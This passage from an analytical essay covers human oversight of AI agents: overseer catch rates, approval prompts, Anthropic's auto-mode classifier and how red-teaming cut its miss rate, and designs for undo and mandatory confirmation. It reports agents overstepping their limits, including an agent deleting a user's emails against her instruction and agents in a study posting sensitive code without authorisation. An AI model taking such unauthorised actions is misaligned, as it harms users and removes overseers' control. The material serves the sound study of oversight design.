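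Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Suppose a tired overseer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident, and the developer counts her approval as a success when training the next model. That model may learn to write more confident summaries, which make overseers less likely to look further. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed agent.

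Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The fall in the catch rate over a session supports their concern about attention, but it doesn't show that people lose skills permanently. Their evidence for permanent loss comes largely from other kinds of work and other AI tools, and includes early findings on brain activity in people who used language models to write essays.

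Their proposed remedies include having overseers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, asking them what assumption an approval rests on, and giving them breaks or moving them between tasks. They also recommend choosing overseers who don't benefit from approving the work. Recording a decision first takes much longer than clicking "yes", so it is practical only if the agent makes few requests.

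Another of their remedies is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them, which would estimate the catch rate directly. One person's results would be imprecise, though. Someone who caught 3 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate from about 5% to 36%. Pooling results across a team would give a better estimate and give each person fewer extra requests. It would also make it harder for an employer to rank individuals by their results, a danger that Mitchell and colleagues raise about monitoring overseers.

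A low catch rate is not enough reason to remove approval prompts. If there is no automated check, a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands still prevents some harm. People may also have information that an automated check lacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it.

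For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would have known that it wasn't. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

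Removing prompts could also leave users unaware of what the agent is doing, but many had already removed some or all of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Comparing an automated check only with a careful reviewer therefore overlooks the many people who turn off prompts that come too often.

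### Alternatives to approving every step

An overseer can approve a whole plan instead of each command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that they read plans more carefully, but the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

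Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four forms of oversight with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to intervene as much once such an action appeared. This suggests that plans help mainly by preventing mistakes, and that an overseer who has approved a plan may still need a separate warning if the agent departs from it.

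Developers don't always check for such departures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Making the agent's work easier to read may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but did not make those decisions meaningfully more accurate.

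An undo button can replace some approval requests, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. If undoing a mistake reduces the loss from 10 to 0.2, a perfect check on the action is worth only 0.01. If there is a 40% chance that nobody notices in time and the full loss of 10 follows, the check is worth about 0.21. The assistant should therefore show the office worker what it has changed, especially if the undo option expires.

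Anthropic's auto mode applies this idea to code. The agent can edit files inside the project without approval, because version control keeps the earlier versions. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) reports that OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security guidance, similarly recommends approving easily reversible actions automatically and sending irreversible ones to a person. It also points out that the supervised mode of Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, writes changes to disk before the user approves them. Asking for approval afterwards is reasonable for a draft the user can discard, but it would be useless for an email that has already been sent.

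Automated screening can handle many of the actions in between. A fast first stage of Anthropic's classifier flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

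Screening could also make the remaining requests more informative. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier catches 89% of those and flags 0.4% of the rest. If it sent every flagged action to a person, she would see about 49 requests instead of 10,000, and nearly one in five would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. This is only a rough estimate because the 89% and the 0.4% come from different tests, and nobody in the Claude Code trial reviewed requests selected this way. Still, the browser and clinical studies give some reason to expect people would take such requests more seriously.

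In practice, Claude Code asks less often than this. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The extra time is useful only if screening keeps working when someone tries to defeat it. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the resulting improvements reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7%.

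Some actions should require confirmation no matter how confident the agent or the classifier is. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists financial transfers, deletion, credentials, permission changes and external messages as types of action that each need an explicit oversight rule. The rule can differ by type. A company might let its assistant email colleagues freely but require confirmation before it sends a contract to a client.

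These requests should not count towards an interruption budget. If the office worker's assistant may ask three questions a day and has used them all by noon, it must still ask before transferring money. If she doesn't answer, it should wait, even if that delays the other work in her queue. The designer has to keep the list short, because adding trivial actions would bring back the forty unnecessary requests. Claude Code is even stricter with some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Its classifier is never supposed to approve them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

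### Who decides whether to ask

An overseer can stop a harmful action only if the agent submits it for approval, so the share of harmful actions she stops is the share submitted multiplied by her catch rate. If the agent asks before half of them and she catches 80% of those, she stops 40%. Even if she caught every one submitted, she would stop only half.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. The agent had followed the same instruction for weeks in a small test inbox. In her much larger real inbox, it began deleting messages, apparently because it had lost the instruction when it condensed its working memory. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run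 to her computer.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed the authority a user has given them. They collected 44 real cases and built 286 tasks from them. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code.

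The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, totaling 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was 19.3% with low reasoning effort and 19.1% with high effort.

Agents also showed little extra caution when an unauthorised action would do direct harm. In paired tasks, they exceeded their authority 17.9% of the time when the action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did so more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). A designer therefore can't rely on agents to ask for approval just because the stakes are high or nobody is attacking them.

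In every task, the agent could contact a simulated user, who would refuse any unauthorised action it proposed. Agents consulted this user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking caused it, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to recognise.

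These rates imply that about 77% of the violations came from runs in which the agent had not consulted the user before finishing. The rest occurred even though the agent had consulted a user who would have refused. An agent can ask about one action and then take another without permission, so the number of requests it makes is a poor measure of whether it stays within its authority.

Zhang and colleagues chose situations that had led real agents to overstep, so the 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday use. They also used short tasks and deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. But leaving those actions possible is the relevant test for a system in which the agent alone decides whether to ask.

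Software outside the agent can enforce the decision instead. It can hold every outgoing message to a new recipient until the overseer approves it, however unlikely the agent thinks a mistake is. This rule would have stopped the forum reply if it counted public posts as external messages. A similar rule for deletion would have protected Yue's inbox, even after the agent lost her instruction. Neither rule would stop an agent from archiving a few emails that the user wanted to keep in view, but the user could move those back.
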